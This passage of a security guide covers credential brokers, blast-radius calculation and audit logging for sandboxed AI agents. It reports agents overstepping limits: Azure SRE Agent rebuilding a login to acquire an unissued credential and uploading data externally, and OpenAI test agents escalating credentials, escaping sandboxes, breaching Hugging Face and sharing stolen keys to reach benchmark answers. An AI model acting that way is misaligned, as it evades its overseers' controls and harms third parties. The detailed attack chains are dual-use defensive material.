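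*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a way to keep API keys from nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company. An earlier audit had found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file. Each agent instead sends its requests to a local address, where a helper container in the same Pod adds the key and forwards them. The helper also limits the rate, destination and size of requests. An attacker who takes over an agent can use the helper within those limits but cannot read the keys.

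Services that check signatures, such as AWS, need more from a broker, which has to sign each request itself after checking it.

### Azure SRE Agent's single-use handles

Microsoft redesigned Azure SRE Agent partly because the agent had once acquired a credential on its own. In an early test, the agent was preparing a proposed code change on GitHub when its short-lived token expired. The agent could read the file system that the harness ran on, so it studied the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new access token and refresh token to its own files for later use.

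The agent now held a credential that the harness had never issued, along with a refresh token that could outlast the task. This happened without an attacker, and the expiry had worked as intended.

Microsoft responded by moving tools and generated code into a microVM and keeping the harness outside. The tools still had to log in to GitHub, Azure and other services. A list of approved destinations could not protect the tools' credentials, because the agent needs access to GitHub, where a thief can often use a stolen GitHub token.

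In the design Microsoft described in August 2026, a tool such as `git` requests a credential in the usual way but receives an opaque handle instead. The handle works only at the broker, a proxy on the sandbox's boundary. Microsoft puts four limits on each handle.

| Limit | Example | What the proxy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The push that requested the handle | Use by a later tool call in the same session |
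| One destination | One repository of one organisation | A push to another repository or a public page on GitHub |
| One operation | Pushing one branch | Changing the repository's settings |
| One use | The first request | A copy of the same request |

If the request passes these checks, the proxy adds a short-lived credential to it. According to Microsoft, this credential never enters the microVM's files or memory, the logs, or the text that the model reads. Login and renewal also happen outside the microVM, so the agent no longer has a login procedure to copy. This protection also requires the proxy to refuse requests to GitHub's login pages, since the agent could otherwise ask a person to sign in again.

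A handle resembles the capabilities that Miller and colleagues defend, because it combines a resource with the right to do one thing to it. Its value depends on who decides what access each call should get. If the proxy issued a handle for any repository the generated code named, the handle's limits would be precise but would protect little.

Microsoft's documentation as of June 2026 is less consistent. It describes tool processes both as receiving a short-lived token and as never handling one. It also lists single-use "action tokens" for individual tool calls, which may be an earlier form of the handles. Finally, it mentions a private-network configuration that supplies managed-identity credentials through a mounted volume. If code in the sandbox can read that volume, it can bypass the broker.

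The design may have changed over the summer, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise. A customer who relies on the design should check whether a tool process contains usable tokens during a call.

### Corvic's test of its own broker

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report such a search in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for Corvic, which makes Security Vault, the broker they tested. For each outside service, an operator sets up a "connector" that pairs a credential with the address where the broker may use it. Generated code receives only the connector's name.

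On September 27, 2026, the researchers ran two experiments from inside Corvic's sandbox. One used a connector for GitHub and the other a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics.

As a positive control, the program asked GitHub for the details of the logged-in account, a request that should succeed only with a credential. The program didn't supply a credential, but GitHub returned the details, so the broker must have added one. For the negative controls, the program contacted services that should not receive the credential. Three were echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and their replies contained no credential. OpenAI's service also refused a request because the request lacked authentication.

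The test needed both negative and positive controls because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed the negative ones, and a broker that attached its credential to every request would have passed the positive one.

The researchers also looked for credentials in the sandbox and found none in its 20 environment variables. None of the 12 usual credential files they checked for existed. Requests to the metadata services of AWS and Google Cloud timed out. All 16 probes gave the expected result.

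The FRED connector nevertheless failed to log in because Security Vault was set to send the key in a header, a labelled line at the start of a web request, while FRED requires it in the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error. No credential leaked, but a program that needed the statistics would not have received them.

Kenney and colleagues scored the connector's function separately from the security checks, so the perfect security result does not count this failure. The failure also weakens the FRED experiment, because without one successful login the experiment cannot show that the broker attached the key to any request. If the broker never attached it, the key could not have reached an echo service anyway.

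The paper describes its study as small and calls it a functional check rather than a certification. The study did not test redirects, the renewal of login tokens or an approved service that an attacker controls. But another operator could easily repeat the basic method, which takes one request that must succeed, several that must not carry the credential, and a search for the credential in everything the code can read.

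### Why hiding a credential does not narrow it

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the broker by rating each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings. Five of the threats show the pattern.

| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Code sends the credential to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
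| A thief reuses a long-lived credential | 20 | 8 |
| Prompt injection through material the model reads | 25 | 12 |
| The connector has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |

The authors estimated these scores rather than measuring them, and they were assessing their employer's product. But the small improvement in the last row makes sense, because the outside service determines what a request may do based on its credential, and the broker attaches a genuine one. If that credential permits deletion, the service will delete whatever the request names, even though the code never saw the credential.

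Let *K* be the set of requests that the credential permits, and *F* the set that the broker will forward. Hijacked code can make every request in

*K* ∩ *F*

If the broker checks only the destination, *F* contains every request to that service, and the intersection is all of *K*. The broker narrows access only if it also checks what the request does.

For example, if a company has 30 code repositories, a coding agent may need to push only one branch to one of them. The broad credential in the table gives write access to all 30.

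| Arrangement | What hijacked code can change during the run | What an outsider can change with whatever the code copied | What an outsider can change if the broker leaks the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad credential in the sandbox | 30 repositories | 30 repositories | No broker |
| Broad credential, broker checks only the destination | 30 repositories | Nothing | 30 repositories |
| Broad credential, broker also checks repository, branch and operation | 1 branch | Nothing | 30 repositories |
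| Credential for one repository, same checks | 1 branch | Nothing | 1 repository |

The broker's rules can be more specific than any permission the service offers, which matters when a service issues only one key for the whole account. The credential's own limits still apply when the broker fails, so operators should use both where they can.

The decoy keys give some evidence that narrow credentials are less useful to thieves. In the second round of the Stony Brook experiment, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions. Help Net Security reports that nobody used a restricted key to run a model, while thieves emptied the accounts behind unrestricted ones. The researchers concluded that the bots could tell the two kinds of key apart.

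Even a narrow set of permitted requests can do harm. If the repository in the example is public, hijacked code can use its one permitted push to publish any file in the sandbox. A permitted request can also be a mistake, as when Azure SRE Agent shut down a virtual machine it should have left running.

### CapSeal, a prototype that checks the contents of requests

A broker can reduce *F* further by checking what a request contains. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that does this. The agent first asks the broker for permission for a certain kind of action. If the policy allows it, the agent receives a handle that works only in the current session and submits the details of each request with that handle.

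For web requests, the broker checks the method, address and path, then rejects the request if its body doesn't match a structure the operator has approved. It also rejects any request in which the agent supplies its own login header, and it removes credentials from replies.

For SSH keys, CapSeal's broker instead runs the remote command itself, because an agent given a connection that can sign logins could use that connection for other purposes. The broker accepts only commands that fit an approved template, and it checks that the remote machine holds the expected key before sending anything.

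The paper's abstract describes only an evaluation plan, but the paper also reports results. Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines in which the agent held the credential directly. They used scripted scenarios with fixed prompts, some of which asked the agent to reveal a secret or use it outside the assigned task.

| Result | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent disclosed the web API key when prompted | 100% | 0% |
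| Agent disclosed the SSH key when prompted | 0% | 0% |
| Agent used a credential outside its task | 0% | 0% |
| Agent completed legitimate requests | 100% | 100% |

The first row supports the case for brokers in general, because an agent cannot reveal a key it does not hold. The third row does not support the detailed checks that distinguish CapSeal from a simpler broker, because the baselines did not misuse their credentials either. Even with no misuse in the trials, the 95% confidence interval for each system's misuse rate runs from 0 to 3.7%. A harder set of attacks might reveal a difference between the systems.

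CapSeal increased the median time for a local web request from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds. The difference would not be noticeable next to a language model call, which takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds in Maiti's system.

CapSeal is still a research prototype. Jin and colleagues leave testing SSH on real remote hosts and storing secrets in secure hardware for later work. They assume that no attacker has administrator rights on the machine that runs the broker.

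### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs on a developer's computer. A proxy outside the microVM adds the developer's keys to requests, so the keys should never enter the sandbox. In Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published on November 30, 2026, Peyton Kennedy describes how an attacker could still obtain the keys.

The flaw concerned agent kits, which are packaged configurations that third parties can write. When a developer approves a kit, Docker records the addresses that may receive the key. IT之家's Chinese-language report *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains that on later runs the software checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic's, and did not compare the address with the approved ones. An update to the kit could therefore make the proxy send the real key to an attacker without a new request for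 the developer's approval.

The key did not have to enter the sandbox, because the proxy, which the design trusted with it, delivered it to the wrong place.

The flaw affected 13 services whose integrations shared the same code. It was present from version 0.43.0 until the fix in 0.55.0. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test Anthropic key. PCQuest notes that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation, but developers would have had trouble noticing a theft. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), the logs did not show that the proxy had added a key to a request, so the activity looked legitimate.

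A normal bill doesn't prove that a key is safe either. In the Stony Brook experiment, the OpenAI keys were used briefly after publication and then lay idle for weeks. About a month after the last publication, someone emptied an account in less than 24 hours. Developers who ran third-party kits on an affected version should replace the keys those kits could use, even if they see no strange charges.

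Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy enforce the approved addresses. If an approval has no recorded addresses, the software now treats the approval as missing. This is a fail-safe default of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

Docker had corrected a related weakness a few weeks earlier. As of version 0.51.0, dated November 3, custom secrets without a destination no longer work (Docker, 2026). Before that, the proxy could insert such a secret into a request without having an approved address to check against. Version 0.54.0 strengthened the check that detects changes to a kit's permissions, so some developers had to confirm them again. The flaw Kennedy found remained until the end of the month.

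A broker should compare the destination with the approved list on every request, just before it adds the credential. It should also ask for approval again when an update changes where a credential would go. Checking only at approval protects against a kit that is hostile from the start, but not against one that becomes hostile later.

### One credential for every agent

A broker that uses one powerful credential for all its callers is a confused deputy. Microsoft warns that a user with few permissions could use a shared agent's permissions in this way. The outside service cannot prevent this, because every request arrives with the same valid credential.

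If the reporting service used a broker for its storage, the broker should therefore hold a separate credential for each customer, just as each customer has a separate role. The broker would still have to identify the sandbox correctly, or it would pick the wrong customer's credential.

Kenney and colleagues recommend individual user logins instead of a shared administrator's token, and separate identities for reading and writing. Separating reading from writing is useful even for a single user, because most questions can be answered without changing anything.

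If Azure SRE Agent's identity lacks a permission, the agent can ask the user to approve the operation, which then runs with the user's credentials. Microsoft does not keep those credentials afterwards. This lets the agent's own identity have fewer permissions, but an approved operation can exceed the limits that the company set for the agent. The main safeguard is then the user, who may be asked to approve a request that hostile text produced.

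### A broker on the same machine

If a broker runs on the same machine as the sandbox, code that escapes the sandbox may reach the credentials the broker stores. Maiti's helper runs in the agent's own Pod and depends on the boundary between two containers. CapSeal's broker also runs locally, which is why the assumption about administrator rights matters.

Ordinary computer features can also leak credentials. Docker's release notes for July and August 2026 list several such problems and their fixes (Docker, 2026).

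- SSH sessions copied environment variables, including API keys, from the developer's computer into the sandbox. Version 0.37.1 stopped this by default.
- SSH sessions from Anthropic's Claude desktop program exposed its access tokens inside sandboxes until version 0.38.0.
- On Windows, a crash report could have captured credentials from the memory of the program that manages the sandboxes. Version 0.37.0 excluded that program from crash reporting.

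In both SSH cases, the credential entered the sandbox without passing through the broker. An operator who tests a broker should therefore repeat the search for credentials after connecting by each method developers use, including remote editors.

Moving the broker to a separate machine protects it from a sandbox escape, but a central broker is also a more valuable target. Kenney and colleagues cite an incident at Hugging Face, which disclosed in June 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets stored for its customers' hosted applications. The company advised affected users to replace their secrets. The disclosure did not show that the intruders had taken every secret, but customers had to treat all the affected ones as exposed.

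### Secrets in the replies

A broker protects only the credentials it adds, not secrets that a service returns as ordinary data. In the earlier incident with a customer's credential, Azure SRE Agent had permission to read the repository that contained it. The agent quoted the credential in its investigation summary and saved it to its memory store, where nobody would think to look when replacing credentials.

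The same can happen with a command that lists a storage account's keys, or with a log where a program has recorded a password. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it. This can keep a secret out of the model's text and memory, but it may not keep the secret from generated code, because the output can enter the sandbox before the filter examines it. Filters that look for known patterns can also miss credentials in an unfamiliar format. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own search.

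Refusing the operation is more reliable. A sandbox that inspects storage accounts rarely needs permission to list their keys, so the operator can leave that permission out of the credential and block the request at the broker. The broker should also handle token renewals itself and keep the new token, because if it forwards a renewal request to the login service and returns the reply unchanged, the code receives a real credential.

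Secrets are harder to hide from the agent in code repositories and logs, which it may have to read. When a secret turns up there, the owner should replace it at once, and the operator should delete the copies from the agent's memory and reports.

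## How far an attacker gets from a compromised sandbox

Even with a narrow policy and a carefully designed broker, an operator should work out a sandbox's blast radius, which is everything an attacker could read, change or start after taking full control of it. The blast radius can extend far beyond the sandbox's own permissions, because an attacker can often use one identity to take over another.

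### Calculating the blast radius

The calculation treats the company's identities as a graph. Each identity is a node, and an edge runs from identity *u* to identity *v* if someone who controls *u* can do at least one of these things:

- obtain *v*'s credentials, for example by reading a file that contains them
- pass *v*'s role to a new program and run code under it
- change *v*'s policy so that *u* may use *v*

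The operator then finds every identity the attacker can reach.

1. Start a list with the sandbox's own identity, *s*.
2. Follow the edges from each identity on the list, and add every identity they lead to.
3. Repeat until a full pass adds nothing.
4. Combine the permissions of all the identities on the list.

If *N*(*s*) is the finished list and *G*(*v*) contains the permissions granted to identity *v*, the blast radius is

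⋃ *G*(*v*), for all *v* in *N*(*s*)

If an identity can rewrite its own permissions, *G*(*v*) has to include everything it could grant itself.

In the reporting service, a chart sandbox's role should not be able to act as any other identity. An attacker who compromises the sandbox then gets only that role's permissions.

Now suppose every sandbox role may also read a folder of shared reference files, such as exchange rates. A developer saves a settings file there containing the password for the deployment account, which the company uses to release new versions of its programs. That account can replace the harness's code, and it can pass the billing job's role to a new program. An attacker who compromises a sandbox can now reach four identities instead of one: the sandbox's role, the deployment account, the harness and the billing job.

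| Scope of the sandbox's role | Sales files an attacker can read | Sales files once the password is readable |
|---|---|---|
| Whole store | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| One customer | 500 | 20,000 |
| One task | 1 | 20,000 |

In all three cases the attacker can also change invoices and start new sandboxes. They can keep their access after the operator deletes the original sandbox by replacing the harness's code. One misplaced password makes the narrow role ineffective, even though its policy hasn't changed. A sandbox with no role is just as exposed if its container image includes the same settings file.

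The best repair is to change the password and keep the new one out of the sandbox's reach. Restricting the deployment account also helps, but the operator then has to work out again what an attacker can reach. If the account can no longer access the harness but can still pass the billing role, an attacker with the task role can reach only one sales file but still has access to the invoices.

### Permissions that are harmless only when separate

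Suppose the developer had encrypted the settings file with the same key that protects the sales files. Reading the settings file would then require permission both to read the shared folder and to use the key. The chart role needs both permissions, because it uses the key for the August sales file and the folder for the exchange rates, so an attacker with that role could still read the deployment password.

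A company can easily approve such a pair by accident. For example, one reviewer allows the role to use the key in March, when the role can read only sales files. Another allows it to read the folder in June, after noting that the settings file is encrypted. Each permission looks safe on its own. Encrypting the settings file with a separate key would prevent the role from decrypting it.

The permissions may even belong to different identities. If the company encrypts the file before uploading it, an attacker who controls two identities can download it under one and decrypt it under the other. A search that examines each identity separately will miss this, so the second step of the calculation needs a correction. After each pass, the operator should pool the permissions found so far and check what the whole pool allows. If *N*ₖ is the list after *k* passes and *U*ₖ the pooled permissions of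 everything on it, then

*N*ₖ₊₁ = *N*ₖ ∪ {*v* : *U*ₖ is enough to take over *v*}

Nicolas Blank makes the same point to IT-Online, saying that an identity that can read several data sources, call management services and retrieve secrets may allow combinations that nobody considered when approving each permission. The security company Delinea, in *Every credential was a read*, argues that finding the sequence that joins such weaknesses now takes little effort. Delinea has products to sell, but the incident it describes supports the claim.

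### How read-only access became administrative at OpenAI

During the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models ran as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted itself. According to OpenAI's technical report, many sandboxes shared the same credential for this service by design.

On June 26, 2026, agents found that the service did not properly check a token's scope when renewing it. They used this flaw to turn the shared credential, which was meant for reading packages, into an administrator credential. They then created their own administrator accounts and kept control of the service until OpenAI took it offline on July 5. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new sandboxes and blocked the faulty function.

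The breach of Hugging Face came later and used a separate flaw in the same service. From July 8, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt service, which had network access that the sandboxes lacked. OpenAI's dates show that the company had already fixed the identity flaw when the agents got out, although an earlier account, GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), presents the two flaws as parts of one escape.

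An operator who had calculated the blast radius from written policies would have missed the edge from the shared credential to an administrator, which existed only because the service failed to enforce its own rules. The calculation therefore gives a minimum of what an attacker could reach. To estimate a worse case, an operator can repeat it assuming that an attacker controls every service the sandbox can contact, and add those services' identities and network access to the list. GitLab similarly advises operators to secure any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet.

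The shared service also connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. Agents left notes for each other there, and OpenAI says they didn't need to exploit a flaw because the shared credential already allowed it. When one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on July 10, it posted them for the others. If several sandboxes can write to a place that all of them read, an estimate of how far an attacker gets should start with all their identities, since any credential one sandbox finds is available to the rest.

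### What the agents took from Hugging Face

The agents used the exposed user credentials to upload a dataset to Hugging Face's platform. The dataset caused a Hugging Face worker, a program that processes datasets, to reveal credentials from its own environment. Later on July 11, the agents ran commands on one worker, and eventually on 41.

| Credential the agents obtained | What they did with it |
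|---|---|
| A worker's Kubernetes token | Read the credential of a tool that manages access to clusters |
| The access tool's credential | Listed about 54 destinations and gained administrator-level access to a cluster |
| A key for the company's private network | Got past network protections around the code repositories |
| A key for the code repositories | Changed a private repository and proposed a change to its code |
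| Material for signing identity tokens | Forged a token and downloaded a 731 MB private benchmark file |

They also collected credentials for databases, several cloud environments and the company's messaging platform, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. They downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, under 13 hours passed between the first commands on one worker and administrative access across several clusters.

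Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the same progression, from one worker to its machine and then to several clusters over a weekend. The two companies' records also agree on some of the credentials involved. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' saved files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response.

After the first foothold, nearly every step used a credential or permission that Hugging Face's systems were built to accept, according to *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, an analysis on the personal blog trackr.live based on Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Most of this movement required no new software flaw. One program, which attached storage to containers, had permission to create Pods anywhere in its cluster, which the agents used to take over whole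 machines. The access tool's credential was shared across clusters and carried administrator rights, so stealing it once gave access to more than one. The blog reports administrator access to two clusters within a second, while OpenAI reports administrator access to one and a privileged Pod in another.

Some limits held. One agent obtained the temporary credentials of a worker's machine and could read information about that machine and its Pod, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and for the cluster's secrets. That identity gave little access by itself, but the agents had other routes to the same secrets, and blocking one route protects a target only if no other route leads to it.

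The agents got into the first worker by uploading a file for it to process. None of the three kinds of edge covers this upload either, because the agents did not have the worker's credentials and could not assign its role or change its policy. An operator should therefore add a possible edge wherever a more powerful program opens something a sandbox has written. In the reporting service, the harness opens a chart to check that it is a real image. A flaw in the image software could give an attacker the harness's identity, so a separate program with no credentials should do the checking.

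The agents did less damage than their credentials allowed. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) includes an account in which the only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to concern the benchmarks. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. The agents were looking for test answers, but an attacker who wanted to sell data or cause an outage could have used the same credentials differently. Operators can't control an attacker's goal, so they should plan for everything an identity's permissions allow.

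### A wrong shutdown with valid authority

Narrow permissions cannot ensure that a permitted action is a good idea. Azure SRE Agent was authorized to shut down a virtual machine when it wrongly did so after completing only three of five required safety checks. Removing the permission would have prevented the mistake, but also every legitimate shutdown. Limiting it to certain machines would have reduced the possible damage without improving the decision.

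This problem calls for a check on each action, made outside the agent. Microsoft is building a guard that checks the operation, its target and the evidence for it before allowing a change. Restarting a machine is less drastic than shutting it down and releasing its resources. A disposable test machine matters less than one that a production service depends on. A machine that has demonstrably stopped responding is a better candidate for shutdown than one whose checks are incomplete. Actions with low risk and current evidence would proceed, and the rest would wait for a person.

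Microsoft calls this layer the least settled part of its design and gives no error rates for it. For the shutdown, it would have been enough to have a program outside the agent refuse the request unless all five checks had succeeded within the last few minutes. Microsoft's guard is more useful for actions whose checks nobody can list in advance.

Human approval is the more established control, but it works only if every route to the action passes through it. The mistaken shutdown happened through a route that Microsoft's approval policy did not intercept. If the system asks for approval too often, the person ends up operating it "one click at a time", as Microsoft puts it. An operator can instead require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse.

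### An image sent to an outside service

In another of Microsoft's incidents, someone asked Azure SRE Agent to interpret a screenshot in an alert. The agent had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the image and read the text that came back. The image was only test data, but a customer's screenshot could have ended up on an unknown company's server in the same way.

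The agent needed no cloud permission to send the image, because it already had the data and the outside service accepted uploads from anyone. No change to the sandbox's role would have stopped the upload, since the role's policy applies only when a service checks it. The agent's instructions prohibited sending data out, but the network allowed the upload.

Microsoft blocks all outgoing connections by default and enforces the block outside the microVM, where the agent can't change it. The agent may still try to contact the text-recognition service, but the request fails.

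Giving agents an approved image reader would also remove their reason to look for one. OpenAI's incident suggests that this matters, because agents that could not finish a task by the intended route were much more likely to look for another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (about 22%) that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes. This is a correlation within one unusual test, and better tools do not replace the network block.

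### Data that leaves through permitted destinations

A sandbox that blocks unknown destinations can still reach known ones, such as GitHub, where an attacker may have an account. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents used a dataset on Hugging Face's platform to exchange instructions and results with the workers they controlled. A list of approved addresses that included the platform would have let this traffic through.

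A broker that also checks the repository and the operation closes much of this gap. The operator also has to restrict where the permitted services can connect. GitLab recommends limiting a package service's outgoing connections to the package sources it serves, and blocking any functions that a sandbox never needs. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment.

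Even with these controls, a permitted request can still contain hidden data. Limiting the size and number of requests slows a leak, but a password or a short customer list takes up very little space. The amount of data in the sandbox is easier to control, which is another reason to copy in only the August sales file.

The chart is also a permitted route out of the sandbox, so a hijacked program could hide sales figures in the image and the harness would deliver them. In the reporting service this does little harm, because the chart goes to an employee who chose the file and is already allowed to read it. If the sandbox also held another customer's file, the chart could pass one company's figures to the other. Keeping only one customer's data in each sandbox prevents this without the need to inspect images.

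### Kernel escapes

So far, the blast-radius calculation covers only an attacker who starts with one sandbox's identity. An attacker who escapes from a container may start with many identities, because containers on the same machine share a kernel. A flaw in that kernel can give code in one container control of the whole machine, including the credentials of the other programs there.

Suppose one machine runs sandboxes for ten customers, and each has a role that covers its customer's 500 files.

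| What else is true of the machine | Sales files exposed by a kernel escape |
|---|---|
| Nothing else of value runs there | 5,000 |
| The harness also runs there | 20,000 |
| The sandboxes have no roles, and each holds a copy of one file | 10 |

In the last case, neither the harness nor any other program with access to the store runs on the machine, and the machine's own role cannot read the store. An attacker can still escape the sandbox, but withholding identities leaves much less to collect.

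OpenAI recorded such an escape on July 19, separate from the Hugging Face breach. Agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape an Artifactory container and take control of its host machine. They also gained administrator rights over the cluster. More than an hour before the escape, agents had used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. Patching the kernel alone would not have blocked access through the stolen credentials.

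Stronger isolation and prompt patching of known flaws protect against kernel escapes. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers for this reason, and OpenAI made them mandatory for sandboxes in the affected environment. In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist says that containers fail to contain code because of kernel vulnerabilities, and that user namespaces, a Linux feature that separates a container's user accounts from the host's, may make the problem worse.

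A virtual machine is a stronger boundary, but it still needs other controls. On July 9, an agent in OpenAI's test gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the package service, which they still allowed.

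## Recording what the identity did

To see what an attacker did with a sandbox's identity, an operator needs an audit record that connects each request to the task behind it, because a blast-radius calculation cannot show this. The record must include the sandbox, the caller it acted for, the role and scope it used, the resource it acted on, and the result. Microsoft recommends mostly the same fields for agents, plus the time and a correlation identifier, a value that appears in several logs so that an investigator can match their entries.

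### One complete record

Suppose employee 3309 of customer 17 asks about the August sales file, and the harness gives the job the number 4821. A complete record of the program reading that file could look like this.

```json
{
  "run": "run-4821",
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:30:07Z",
  "sandbox": "sandbox-7f3a",
  "caller": "customer-17/employee-3309",
  "role": "customer-17",
  "scope": [
    "read customers/17/sales/2026-08.csv",
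    "write customers/17/charts/run-4821.png"
  ],
  "scope_ends": "2026-10-07T09:40:00Z",
  "action": "s3:GetObject",
  "resource": "customers/17/sales/2026-08.csv",
  "result": "allowed"
}
```

The scope comes from the session policy that the harness issued for the run. If the harness doesn't save a copy, an investigator can see that the program read the August file but may not be able to tell what else it could have read.

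Suppose programs for customers 17 and 23 are running at the same time, and customer 17's program requests one of customer 23's files. The identity used for the request determines what we can learn from the storage service's log.

| Question | Separate session for each run | One role and session name for all customers | Harness's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sandbox acted? | The one for run 4821 | Unknown | Unknown |
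| For which caller? | Employee 3309, through the run number | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did generated code make the request? | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Under which role? | Customer 17's | The shared role | The harness's |
| On what resource, with what result? | Customer 23's file, refused | Customer 23's file, allowed | Customer 23's file, allowed |

If the identity were shared, an investigator would probably assume customer 23's own program had requested the file, and would miss the breach. Microsoft describes investigations that stall this way even though the logs exist, because nobody has settled whose identity the agent was using.

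When the sandbox has no role, the harness downloads the file and the harness appears in the storage log, so the harness has to record which run each download was for. A credential broker has to do the same for each request it adds a key to. The logs of the flawed Docker Sandboxes proxy lacked such entries.

### Joining three logs

No single log contains the whole record.

| Log | What it shows | What it leaves out |
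|---|---|---|
| Harness | The employee, the chosen file, the policy and the sandbox | What the program did |
| Sandbox | The code, the commands and their output | Whether an outside service accepted a request |
| Service | The identity, action, resource and result | The employee's question and the code |

The harness can connect them as follows.

1. Before the model writes any code, the harness creates the number run-4821 and records it with the employee, the file and the policy.
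2. It starts the sandbox and adds the sandbox's session number to the same entry.
3. It sends a trace identifier with each piece of code. AWS accepts one in the calls that start, use and stop a Code Interpreter session. The identifier has a fixed format, so the harness has to record it next to run-4821.
4. When it requests the credential for storage, it uses run-4821 as the session name.

An investigator can then start from any of the three logs. For example, if the storage log shows that run-4821 tried to read customer 23's file, the investigator can see in the harness's log that the employee had asked only about August. The sandbox's log shows whether the file's name was written into the program or taken from text in the sales file. The second case would suggest prompt injection.

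A log that contains only the model's answer to the employee is "useless for forensics", according to Microsoft, because it leaves out the tool calls and the decisions of the services that received them.

If a program inside the sandbox writes the sandbox's log, that log is the least trustworthy of the three, because hostile code may be able to change or delete the entries. It is better for the platform to record the code as it enters and the output as it leaves. Even then, the log may contain only the line that installs a package, and nothing about what the package did afterwards.

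### Carrying the run and the employee into AWS's log

By default, CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, identifies a role but not which of the reporting service's runs or employees was involved. The harness can attach three kinds of label when it takes on customer 17's role.

| Label | Value for this run | Where it appears in CloudTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Session name | `run-4821` | In the identity on each request |
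| Source identity | `employee-3309` | On most requests, even after a change of role |
| Session tag | `customer=17` | On the request that took on the role |

The session name is the most useful for auditing because every request carries it as part of the identity's full name.

AWS (2021) introduced source identity so that investigators would no longer have to piece together several log entries, sometimes from different accounts, to find the person behind a role. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, nobody can change the value once it is set. This protects the record, but in the reporting service, if the harness's session already has a source identity, such as the name of the engineer who started it, every employee's run will carry that engineer's name. The harness should therefore run without one. The customer's role also has to permit source identity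 to be set, or AWS refuses the whole request with an "access denied" error.

Session tags are mainly for access decisions. AWS makes them available to policies on every later request, so one policy can limit each session to the folder that matches its customer tag. They are less useful for auditing. According to AWS's *Enrich CloudTrail events by adding resource tag keys*, later log entries include them only in an event data store (a searchable collection of log entries) that the AWS customer has configured to add them.

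An operator can make the labels mandatory. In AWS, a role's trust policy can reject any request to assume the role that lacks a session name or source identity in the required form. The generated code should not have permission to assume roles, because that permission would let it choose its own labels.

These labels record what the harness claims about the employee and grant none of the employee's rights. For agents that serve a company's own staff, AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes a form of delegated identity that adds the signed-in user's ID to all the role's logged actions.

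### What AgentCore logs by default

By default, CloudTrail records management events, such as creating a resource or changing a policy, but not data events, such as reading a file. The customer has to turn on data event logging and pay for it, and AWS notes that data events never appear in CloudTrail's built-in event history.

Running code in AgentCore is a data event, which the default settings don't log, so an operator who keeps them can see that somebody created an interpreter but not whether anyone used it. Sonrai Security calls this "an unlogged (by default) role assumption". The table lists the settings that BeyondTrust found in 2026.

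| Activity | Logged by default? | What the operator can add |
|---|---|---|
| Creating an AgentCore resource and passing it a role | Yes | Nothing needed |
| Starting a session or running code | No | Data events |
| Text of commands sent to Runtime or Harness | Yes, in a separate log | Nothing needed |
| Text of code sent to Code Interpreter, and its output | No | Log delivery for each interpreter |
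| What happens inside a hosted browser session | No | Nothing available from AWS |

Data events do not include the submitted code. In a sample event that BeyondTrust captured in May 2026, the field for the request's contents is empty. The event records the caller, time, network address and resource, plus a session number and a trace identifier that an investigator can use to find the command in the other log.

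AWS's pages on Code Interpreter logs are hard to reconcile. AWS's *Observability* says that console logs are not available in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, and that each call returns its output directly. AWS also states that the built-in tools provide no logs by default, but the same page explains how to add log delivery. AWS's *AgentCore generated built-in tools observability data* lists the full request and response among the delivered log's fields. In BeyondTrust's test, the delivered log contained both the submitted code and the output, which supports this last page.

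Data event names can also cause mistakes. AWS's *Logging data events* lists the type `AWS::BedrockAgentCore::CodeInterpreter`, while BeyondTrust selects `AWS::BedrockAgentCore::CodeInterpreterCustom` for interpreters that customers create. An operator should run a harmless program containing a distinctive line of text, then check that the call appears in CloudTrail and that the text appears in the delivered log.

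The reporting service also needs data events for S3, where file reads and writes count as data events. Without them, CloudTrail would show that the harness had taken on customer 17's role but not which files the program then read. At 600 runs a day, with one read and one write each, the volume is a manageable 1,200 storage events a day.

### Alerts when a role does something new

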